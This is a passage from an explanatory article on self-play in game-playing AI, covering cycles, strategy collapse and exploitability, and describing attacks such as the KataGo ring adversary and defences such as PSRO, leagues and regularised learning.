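They also tested self-play in two games chosen for being highly non-transitive. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. The other was a continuous relative of Blotto. With the same training budget, the final self-play agent did worse in both games than the agents from three methods that train against a whole population.

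The researchers then kept every agent that self-play had produced during training. In Blotto, this collection slightly outperformed two of the three population methods. In the other game, self-play still came last, but by a smaller margin. At least in Blotto, self-play had found useful strategies and then discarded them. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in games that involve more skill, such as chess or Dota 2.

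### Do cycles shrink as players get better?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that cycles are rare among very weak and very strong strategies and common in between. If height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, the game is shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because many styles have different strengths and weaknesses. Near the top, players have answers to most styles, so results depend more on skill.

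In games like chess and Go, which have no hidden information or chance, a perfect player who takes each side equally often never loses a match overall. No strategy beats it, so it can't be part of a cycle in which each strategy beats the next. In games with hidden information, the best play may require choosing at random among several strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and those strategies can beat one another even at the highest level of play.

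Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that real games contain enormous cycles. In Go, two players could use their early moves to tell each other their strategies, look up the winner in a prearranged table, and have the loser resign. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so these strategies belong in the wide middle. The proof does not show that cycles shrink near the top.

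The researchers tested the hypothesis on nine games, eight of them small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they created about 1,000 agents by varying how far search programs looked ahead and how they made random choices, including some agents that tried to lose. They recorded how every pair fared against each other, found an equilibrium for the whole population, and put the agents it used into the top group. They then removed those agents and repeated the procedure with the rest. The groups were largest at middling levels of skill and smaller at both ends, as the hypothesis predicts.

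A simple learning test gave a similar result. The researchers started with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. With small pools, learning went in cycles. Once the pool exceeded a critical size, learning reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. If a pool contains every style at one level, an agent can beat all its members only by moving up a level. In a large game, though, nobody knows how many styles each level contains.

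This evidence covers only a tiny part of the possible strategies. Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, and the agents all came from a few kinds of search program. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which the researchers used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They caution that the result describes those agents and not necessarily StarCraft itself. They say the hypothesis should also cover Dota 2, but they had no data for it.

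Other evidence for the spinning-top shape is mixed. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using data that included games between people. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that the number of cyclic relations was strongly correlated with strength among the AlphaStar agents, unlike in Hex. That correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles become less common at the highest levels of play. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves found that Blotto and a three-card form of poker did not fit the shape, because higher levels of play required more and more strategies.

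Even if the hypothesis is right, an agent that beats every human may still be in the wide middle of all possible strategies, where cycles are common, rather than at the narrow top. Czarnecki and colleagues say that cycles may affect learning algorithms more than people, because an algorithm that only has to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is weak against others. They cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five as an example.

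### Strategy collapse

An agent can also forget how to beat a wide range of opponents because a narrow strategy is enough against its recent ones. This is called strategy collapse, and it can happen even when another strategy would beat both old and recent opponents. Gavin and Bronz describe forgetting how to beat past versions of the agent as a well-known problem of self-play.

Suppose 1% of an agent's training games are against old versions that attack in the first minute. A change to the network raises its win rate in the other 99% of games by one percentage point but lowers its win rate against early attacks by 50 points. The effect on its overall win rate is

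$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.0049.$$

The change raises the agent's win rate in training games by about half a percentage point, so training favours it. But it also raises the win rate of a person who attacks in the first minute of every game by 50 percentage points.

Once the agent has forgotten the defence, early attacks work again. If a later version rediscovers the attack, the agent has to relearn the defence, and may then forget it again. The agent's forgetting, rather than the game, causes this cycle. Practice against older versions, which took up about 20% of OpenAI Five's games, helps preserve old skills, but it can't prepare the agent for strategies that none of those versions used.

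### Situations that self-play never reaches

Some weaknesses persist without cycles or forgetting, because training corrects only what happens in its games. In simplified form, the change that a learning algorithm makes to a policy is

$$\text{change} \propto \sum_s d(s)\,g(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs in training and $g(s)$ is the change that would improve play in that state. If the agent and its training opponents never reach a state, $d(s)$ is zero, and even a disastrous mistake there adds nothing to the sum.

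An agent that chooses its actions partly at random will try some unusual moves, but it will rarely carry out a whole unusual plan this way. If a plan requires ten unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of completing it from any given moment is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play contained very roughly $10^{14}$ decisions by individual heroes, so the expected number of times it would complete this plan by luck is about one in a million. Dragging creeps around the map takes minutes of game time, far longer than the ten decisions in this example, which take just over a second.

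The calculation assumes that the agent takes each action by chance, independently of the others. But if the first few steps bring some reward, training makes them more common, and the agent may find the rest.

Self-play is also a search for robust strategies rather than for all the ways to beat a given opponent, as Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) note in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*.

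An agent's move in an unvisited state depends on how its network generalises. The network uses the same parameters for many states, so training in one state can change its play in another, which would not happen if it stored a separate move for each state in a table. Sharing parameters is usually an advantage, since almost every position in a long game is new in some detail. But the network can learn a rule that is right in nearly all its training games and wrong in a few.

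Suppose an agent has learned to treat a hero with four allies nearby as safe, but this is wrong in a position that comes up in one game in 10,000. Even if the agent loses every game with that position, fixing the mistake can raise its win rate in training by at most 0.01 percentage points. Its developers would be unlikely to notice the difference. But an opponent who can bring about the position in half of all games would win all of those games. The attacks on Go programs described in the next section steer the game into positions that the programs misjudge.

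### Would more scale solve the problem?

Two facts support the view that more self-play would remove every weakness. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 but beat the world champions after eight times as much training. It also learned, without practising against people, to avoid fights when it was behind. If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, a much stronger agent should also face fewer cycles.

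More training should remove a weakness if the agent's training opponents find it and exploit it often enough to affect learning, and if fixing it doesn't hurt the agent's play elsewhere more than it helps. For example, the 2017 duel bot learned a baiting trick and then learned to counter it.

More training does not necessarily remove a weakness that no training opponent has found. For instance, a longer run might have taught the duel bot to deal with visitors who dragged its creeps around, but this was not guaranteed. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover every strategic dimension of a game, but they give no limit on how long this would take.

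More training also doesn't help if the agent keeps cycling through the same strategies. A rock-paper-scissors player that always picks the move that beats its previous version is as exploitable after three million steps as after three. A developer can use extra computing power to break the cycle, for example by keeping a larger pool of opponents, but that changes the training method as well as its scale. How much cycling matters varies between games. Savcı compared several ways of stabilising self-play and found that his own method had an advantage only where plain self-play cycles.

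Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, but that does not settle the question. In rock-paper-scissors, a new version can win every game against the last one without being any better. Rerun's high rating against many reference agents makes it very unlikely that it had merely cycled between strategies in this way. But most of those agents came from OpenAI Five's own history, so they may never have tried the strategies that worked for people. Matches between Rerun and the 29 teams that beat OpenAI Five in the Arena would have been a better test. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches against people ends about a month before Rerun began training, so it includes none of Rerun's games.

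## How are weaknesses found in agents that beat almost everyone?

Researchers look for weaknesses that self-play has missed by searching for an opponent that beats the agent. In a small game, a computer can calculate the best possible opponent. In a large game, researchers have to use the best opponent they can build, and the agent may still have a serious weakness even if it beats that opponent.

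### Calculating the best possible opponent

A frozen policy makes a two-player game easier to analyse, because its moves follow fixed probabilities, like the roll of a loaded die. Only the opponent still has decisions to make. If both sides see the whole board, a program can find the opponent's best moves by starting at the end of the game and working backwards. Let $V(s)$ be the best average payoff the opponent can get from position $s$, and let $s_a$ be the position that follows move $a$:

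$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the payoff} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent moves} \\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V(s_a) & \text{if the agent moves} \end{cases}$$

The value at the start of the game, averaged over the two seats, is the agent's exploitability. Poker is harder because the opponent can't see the agent's cards, so the opponent has to choose one action against all the hands the agent might hold, giving more weight to the more likely hands.

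For a very simple strategy, a person can do the calculation by hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, consider a player who calls every bet in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has 200 big blinds, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are on the table, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the bet wins three quarters of the time, so the average gain is

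$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(\tfrac{3}{4}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\times 200 = 50 \text{ big blinds per hand.}$$

A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

A serious poker program can't be described that simply, and no-limit hold'em is too large for a computer to work through in full. The version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than $10^{160}$ decision points.

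### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling therefore built an opponent that looks only one action ahead, called local best response (LBR). It plays normal hands against the program under test, but it can also look up what the program would do with any cards. On each turn it does the following:

1. It updates its estimate of the program's cards. At the start, all 1,225 hands that LBR's own cards leave possible are equally likely. After each action, hands with which the program would often take that action become more probable.
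2. It calculates its chance of winning, $w$, if nobody bets again.
3. It compares the available actions and takes the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose the pot contains $P$ chips and LBR has no bet to match. If it bets $b$ chips, the program folds with probability $f$. Against the hands that don't fold, LBR's chance of winning is $w'$. The two values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{check:}\quad & wP,\\
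\text{bet:}\quad & fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+b)-(1-w')b\right].
\end{aligned}$$

With $P = b = 100$, $w = 0.4$, $f = 0.5$ and $w' = 0.3$, checking is worth 40 chips and betting is worth 45, so LBR bets.

LBR plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than the best possible opponent, and its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. This bound can be loose. The best possible opponent wins 50 big blinds per hand against a player who always calls, but LBR won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds to bet.

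LBR then played against four programs from the poker competitions of 2013 to 2016. Each had calculated an approximate equilibrium for a simplified form of poker that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. A fifth program distinguished every hand but still used few bet sizes. The table shows LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Program | LBR could only fold or call | LBR could choose from 56 actions, in every round | The same 56 actions, in the last two rounds only |
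|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| Program that distinguished every hand | −0.42 | 1.61 | 2.40 |

Each competition poker program would lose at least four times as much against its worst-case opponent as it would by folding every hand. Yet in the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs when they played each other. Because the tournament compared programs with similar faults, its results didn't show how large those faults were.

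The fifth program shows why a failed attack is little evidence that a program is hard to beat. When LBR could use only the program's own few bet sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand. An exact best response with the same bet sizes would have won 0.09, so the program had a small weakness that LBR missed. When LBR could use other bet sizes, it won 2.40.

### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

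LBR relies on special features of poker. A more general approach is to use reinforcement learning to find the opponent:

1. Freeze the agent under test, often called the victim.
2. Train a new agent that plays only against the victim and receives a reward for beating it.
3. Measure how often the new agent wins. If it wins a share $p$ of games without draws, the victim's exploitability is at least $2p-1$.
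4. Test the new agent against other players, including weak ones.

Without the last step, the researchers couldn't tell whether they had just trained a stronger player. If the new agent beats the victim but loses to beginners, it must be exploiting something specific to the victim. Such an agent is called an adversarial policy.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) used this approach against agents in simulated robotics games. These agents were not superhuman, and an adversary could often win by causing small changes in their movements. It was unclear whether the method would work on an agent far better than any person.

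*Approximate exploitability* applied a similar approach to a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero that played Go. Its learned opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero chose moves without searching ahead, and 65% when it searched with 800 visits per move. (A visit is one step of the search, which usually adds a position to those considered.) The second result implies an exploitability of at least 0.3. But nobody had tested that copy of AlphaZero against people, and estimates of its strength range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman.

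### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. The network alone plays like a weak professional, but with more than 128 search visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human.

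The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. They started their adversary with a small, randomly initialized network, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of copying good Go. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, it would have used its own network, which predicts a different player's moves poorly.

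The adversary first trained against early versions of KataGo, because it would have learned very little from losing every game to the newest one. It moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. After it reached the newest version, the researchers gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with, then passed as well and won. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and needed 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In one sample of games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. But the trick mostly failed once KataGo searched even a little,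 and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

The researchers then repeated the attack on a version of KataGo with that rule. The second adversary found a much more serious weakness, which also worked without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Implied exploitability (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
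| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from 50 games. At 10 million visits, the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. The adversary still won most of its games against a program that would need over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran many searches in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker for the same number of visits.

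Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used for KataGo, and an earlier version trained with about half as much already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The difference in training games is even larger, with about 1 million for the adversary and about 57 million for KataGo.

### How a ring of stones defeats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then capturing it.

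In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10, because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside, and over the next hundred moves KataGo did nothing effective to save it. Until move 189, KataGo could have rescued the ring with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found.

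KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network fails to track where the ring begins. As information about liberties passes around the ring, the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They changed a single stone to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo then judged the position very differently. A few parts of the network's 26th layer also responded very differently to complete and broken rings. This shows that the ring shape matters but does not prove that the network counts liberties twice.

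Such rings are rare in normal play, so self-play gave KataGo little training in handling them. An early version of KataGo was harder to beat with the final attack than the newest version was. The early version made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including many unnecessary ones, and some of them happened to save the ring. It was probably no better at judging rings.

More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. At the last winnable position in each of ten lost games, KataGo chose a losing move every time with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. However, the adversary learned to set traps further ahead when it trained against deeper search. In five positions from games KataGo played with a million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

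### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level against the public on the KGS Go server. It had been trained to predict KataGo's replies, which put it at a disadvantage against people, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much.

Playing strangely is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tried simple programs that placed stones at random, stayed near the edge or mirrored KataGo's moves. One won almost half its games as White when KataGo played without search, but none did well once KataGo used at least four visits per move. The ring attack, by contrast, is a specific plan that takes more than a hundred moves to carry out.

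The plan also works, to some extent, against other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several top programs.

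The attack therefore exploits a general misunderstanding rather than one exact sequence of moves. Finding the weakness took a million games with a copy of KataGo's network, but a person can recognise and use it without either of those, and without superhuman calculation.

KataGo's history also shows that people's failure to find a weakness is weak evidence that none exists. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. By comparison, OpenAI Five's public Arena lasted four days, and its players had no copy of the network to practise against.

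KataGo's developer later added ring positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained adversaries still beat the updated versions.

### Exploiters in fighting games

Researchers have also used trained opponents to compare kinds of self-play. Zihan Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (not the 2024 overview of the same name), includes a study of two-player fighting games on a platform called FightLadder. Ding and colleagues, who first published the study in 2024, trained agents with several standard methods and then trained exploiters against the finished agents.

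The exploiters beat the agents from every method. Agents trained against a population of opponents resisted them better, as did agents from league training, where some members of the population are trained only to find the others' weaknesses. This supports the idea that the choice of training opponents affects robustness. But each result is only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, and a stronger exploiter could change the ranking.

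### Taking away an agent's moves

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies another kind of attack, in which the attacker deletes some of an agent's legal moves before the agent chooses. The attacker learns which deletions do the most damage, but it must leave at least one move in each situation. The agent does not know about the attacker and continues to train with the remaining moves.

Kujur tested this mainly on small poker games. The largest, a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards, has 5,531 distinct situations for the agent. Without interference, a neural-network agent lost an average of 0.09 points per hand. It lost 0.63 when moves were deleted at random and 3.00 when a learned attacker chose the deletions. In standard Leduc, Kujur also deleted moves at random in exactly as many situations as the learned attacker did. The learned attack still did more than twice as much damage,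 so it matters which moves are missing.

Seeing the agent's private cards made the attack stronger but wasn't necessary. In standard Leduc, an attacker that could see them reduced the agent's average result to −2.30. An attacker that saw only the betting and the public card reduced it to −1.71, compared with −0.98 for random deletions.

However, these losses don't show that the agent's strategy was weak. Even an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors loses every game if an attacker leaves it only rock and plays paper. An adversarial policy in Go can only place stones or pass, like any other player, whereas Kujur's attacker needs control over the game. The test is more relevant to a robot whose motor fails or a program that loses access to a tool. The results also come from a single-author preprint on small games, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a game such as Dota 2.

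### Did Shin Jin-seo exploit a weakness in KataGo?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. Pelrine and others had already beaten KataGo with the ring attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says only that this was the first official series win against KataGo under the match's handicap.

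Shin Jin-seo started each game against KataGo with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Before the series, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

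| Date | Result | Moves | How the lead developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | Shin lost his lead after a mistake in the lower right |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one stage |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | His estimated chance never fell below 95% |

The accounts of the games don't describe a ring attack, and the games don't resemble one. In a ring attack, the human is usually far behind until a sudden capture reverses the result. Shin was ahead from the first move and protected that lead in both of his wins. The lead shrank from about 18 points to 4.5 in the second game and to 11.5 in the third. A leading player may give up points for safety, but if Shin had found a serious weakness, he would probably have gained points.

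He came closest to using a known weakness in the opening of the second game. Yangcheng Evening News identifies the opening as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated sequence in one corner. Wang and colleagues list variations of it among the openings that Go programs have misplayed, but also report that KataGo's developer had fixed the problem by adding many of them to its training.

Shin used the opening to settle about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less room to catch up, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he played the long sequence without an error. With move 102, he cut KataGo's large central group in two and won the fight that followed, although he had planned to avoid fighting.

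In the third game, he avoided even that risk. He stayed out of complicated fights and built territory along the top and towards the centre, according to Tiền Phong's *Một 'bước đi thần thánh' vượt xa trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

After the series, Shin said KataGo's weakness was that it took no desperate risks even when behind. That may have made his lead easier to defend, and he had spent months studying the program. But he was describing a general tendency, not a position that KataGo reliably misjudges. Handicap games weren't new to KataGo either, since its normal training includes them.

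The evidence therefore suggests that Shin won through preparation and strong play with a head start. The reports don't cover every move, so they can't rule out a smaller misjudgement by KataGo. Shin said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with two extra stones. Pelrine, who knew about the rings, could give a version of KataGo nine extra stones and still win.

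## Which changes to training make an agent harder to exploit?

KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training to counter the ring attack, but new attacks still worked. Developers can also act earlier by changing which opponents an agent practises against or how it learns from the results. To test any defence, researchers need to freeze the finished agent and train new attackers against it, because an agent may learn to stop one attack and still lose to a slight variation of it.

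### Practice against old versions

OpenAI Five played about 20% of its training games against older versions of itself, to avoid strategy collapse. Berner and colleagues did not pick these opponents evenly. Each saved version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the program chose it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Every ten iterations, the program added the current agent to the pool and gave it the highest score in the pool. If the current agent lost to version $i$, the score of that version stayed the same. If it won, the program lowered the score:

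$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of saved versions and $\eta$ is 0.01.

The division by $p_i$ corrects for how often the program picks each version. Suppose the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$. In each game against the pool, the expected drop in that version's score is

$$p_i \times w_i \times \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}.$$

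The probability $p_i$ cancels, so a version's score falls faster only if the current agent beats it more often. If one version in a pool of 100 always loses to the current agent and another loses half the time, their scores differ by about 1 after 20,000 games against the pool, and the program then picks the tougher version about 2.7 times as often.

Early in training, OpenAI Five improved so quickly that old versions soon stopped being useful opponents. Later it played against many more of its old versions, which Berner and colleagues interpret as a sign that progress had slowed.

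Playing against old versions of the agent probably left OpenAI with less useful training data. An old version's decisions are too stale to learn from, so a game against it presumably provides useful data from one side only. If so, playing 20% of games this way reduces the useful data by about 10%. The benefit is harder to estimate because the team set many details of the training system without full comparison tests.

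Gavin and Bronz did run such a test with their simulated drones. They used prioritised fictitious self-play, a method known from DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar. Their agents played half of their games against the newest opponent. For the other half, the program weighted each saved opponent by

$$(1-x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the learner's average score against that opponent, from 0 to 1. It therefore picked an opponent against which the learner scored 0.5 about 25 times as often as one against which it scored 0.9. For the pursuers, a quick catch scored more than a slow one, so evaders that held out for longer came up more often. Gavin and Bronz report that this produced policies that were more robust to different opponents. Training both sides took about five and a half hours on one desktop computer.

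A pool of the agent's past versions contains only strategies the agent itself has played, however well a program picks opponents from it. Training against past versions isn't always necessary for strong play, since the Generals.io agent topped its ranking after training only against its current self.

### Training opponents to find the gaps

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that creates new opponents on purpose. It builds on an older algorithm called double oracle, which Rudolph and colleagues explain:

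1. Start with a single policy.
2. Let all the policies found so far play one another, and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the choice of policy as a small game of its own, and use the table to calculate its equilibrium. The result is a mixture, such as policy A 70% of the time and policy B 30%.
4. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the collection and return to step 2.

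In rock-paper-scissors, the method finishes after three policies:

| Policies so far | Equilibrium among them | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | Nothing gains |

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained only against its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) stops this cycle by keeping the earlier strategies. Once it has all three, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, which no opponent can beat on average.

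If every new policy is an exact best response, the mixture's exploitability eventually approaches zero. In practice, step 4 is a full reinforcement learning problem, and a large game may need very many rounds. The developer also has to keep the networks, because the finished player picks one of them at random before each game.

Rudolph and colleagues tested this in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. PSRO did poorly in three of them. In a fourth, a version of Hex with hidden moves on a 3×3 board, PSRO found an exact equilibrium in some runs and failed in others under several of the settings tested. But each run lasted only 10 million steps, which PSRO had to divide among successive opponents. The researchers also tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants.

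Straka and colleagues list three kinds of agent in AlphaStar's league: main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents learn to play well against everyone. Main exploiters train to beat the main agents, while league exploiters look for weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter only has to expose a fault so that the main agents can practise against it, so it doesn't have to be good at the game in general.

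The invented example of over-aggressive play shows how exploiters and prioritised sampling could work together. In that example, caution was better than aggression only if punishers made up more than 12.5% of the learner's opponents. If the program draws every opponent from the pool with the weighting used by Gavin and Bronz, an aggressive opponent, which the aggressive learner beats half the time, has a weight of 0.25. A punisher, which it beats 30% of the time, has a weight of 0.49. Punishers then need to make up only about 7% of the pool to reach 12.5% of the learner's opponents. But the weighting can't select punishers if the pool contains none, so someone has to train one first.

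Training exploiters can take a lot of computing power. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the original ring attacker took about 10% of the computing power used to train KataGo, slightly less than Wang and colleagues had estimated. Finding that weakness during training might have required a similar amount for a single exploiter. Leagues seem to help, but they don't remove every weakness. In the fighting games of Ding's thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, league-trained agents resisted new exploiters better than most other agents did, but the exploiters still beat them.

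With a large population, developers also have to decide which opponents to keep. Anne and colleagues tested a method that treats two opponents as different if they rank the players on the other side differently. For example, two mice count as different if one finds cat A harder to escape than cat B and the other finds cat B harder. In three small games, choosing opponents through a tournament produced stronger and more varied populations than choosing them by their behaviour. However, the ranking method needs a large tournament, and most of the games are played only to choose opponents. The study compared whole populations, so it doesn't show how hard a single agent trained against them would be to exploit.

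### Discouraging extreme policies

A developer can also leave the opponents as they are and change the learning rule. Regularisation penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is often random play. One such rule, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\right].$$

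Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, $\rho$ is the reference policy, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours high-value actions. The second pulls the policy towards the reference with strength $\alpha$. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a larger $\beta$ allows bigger steps.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards random play is enough to break the cycle. Without it, a policy that changes gradually circles the even mixture, and the product of its three probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ never changes. With a penalty of strength $\alpha$,

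$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(r\,p\,s) = \alpha\sum_{x\in\{r,p,s\}}(3x-1)\log(3x).$$

The two factors in an option's term are both positive if its probability is above one third and both negative if it is below, so their product is positive in both cases. $r\,p\,s$ therefore rises until all three probabilities equal one third. The policy spirals inwards, and its latest version becomes unexploitable without averaging.

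This works perfectly only because random play is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. In other games, the penalty makes the agent keep playing bad moves. If one of two moves is worth 0.2 points more than the other, the policy settles at odds of $e^{0.2/\alpha}$ to 1 in favour of the better move. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent still chooses the worse move 12% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.02$, it does so about once in 22,000 moves. A strong penalty stabilises learning but leaves mistakes in the policy, and a weak one may not stop the cycling.

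DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash gets around this by replacing the reference with the current policy once that policy has settled, then continuing to learn. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* reports that DeepNash reached third place among players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and won nearly every match against existing bots. These results show that the approach works in a very large game, but a ranking reflects average strength and gives little information about the worst case.

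### How well Ataraxos stood up to champions

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* how they trained Ataraxos, the program that beat the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer. They began with a strong penalty and large changes to the policy, which let the program improve quickly, and then reduced both together. Keeping the size of the changes in proportion to the penalty prevents the cycling and chaotic behaviour that hidden information otherwise causes.

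They also designed the match to give Niemeijer a chance to find weaknesses. They told him the program would not adapt to him, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him an extra $100 for each win. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought Ataraxos was at a large disadvantage because only its opponent could adapt. Afterwards, visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship played 40 games against the program and won two.

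The team used the same techniques to train a separate program for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with 8 pieces a side instead of 40. The program won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions. These opponents had more time to look for a weakness than OG had against OpenAI Five.

Ataraxos may still have a serious weakness. Go players had used KataGo for years before a trained adversary found the ring attack. An adversary that plays a million games against a copy of Ataraxos would be a much harder test than 20 games against a champion.

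### Measuring exploitability directly

Rudolph and colleagues also used exact exploitability to compare seven learning methods in their five games. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three runs each. They then repeated the five best settings with ten new runs each, so that a lucky run couldn't decide the comparison. In total they made 7,000 runs, averaging about 49 processor hours each.

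Three general-purpose methods did best and were roughly equal: magnetic mirror descent, PPG, and PPO, which OpenAI used for OpenAI Five. The learning method behind DeepNash came close in some games but was usually worse, as was a method based on fictitious play. PSRO and ESCHER, which adapts a technique from poker programs, were mostly far behind.

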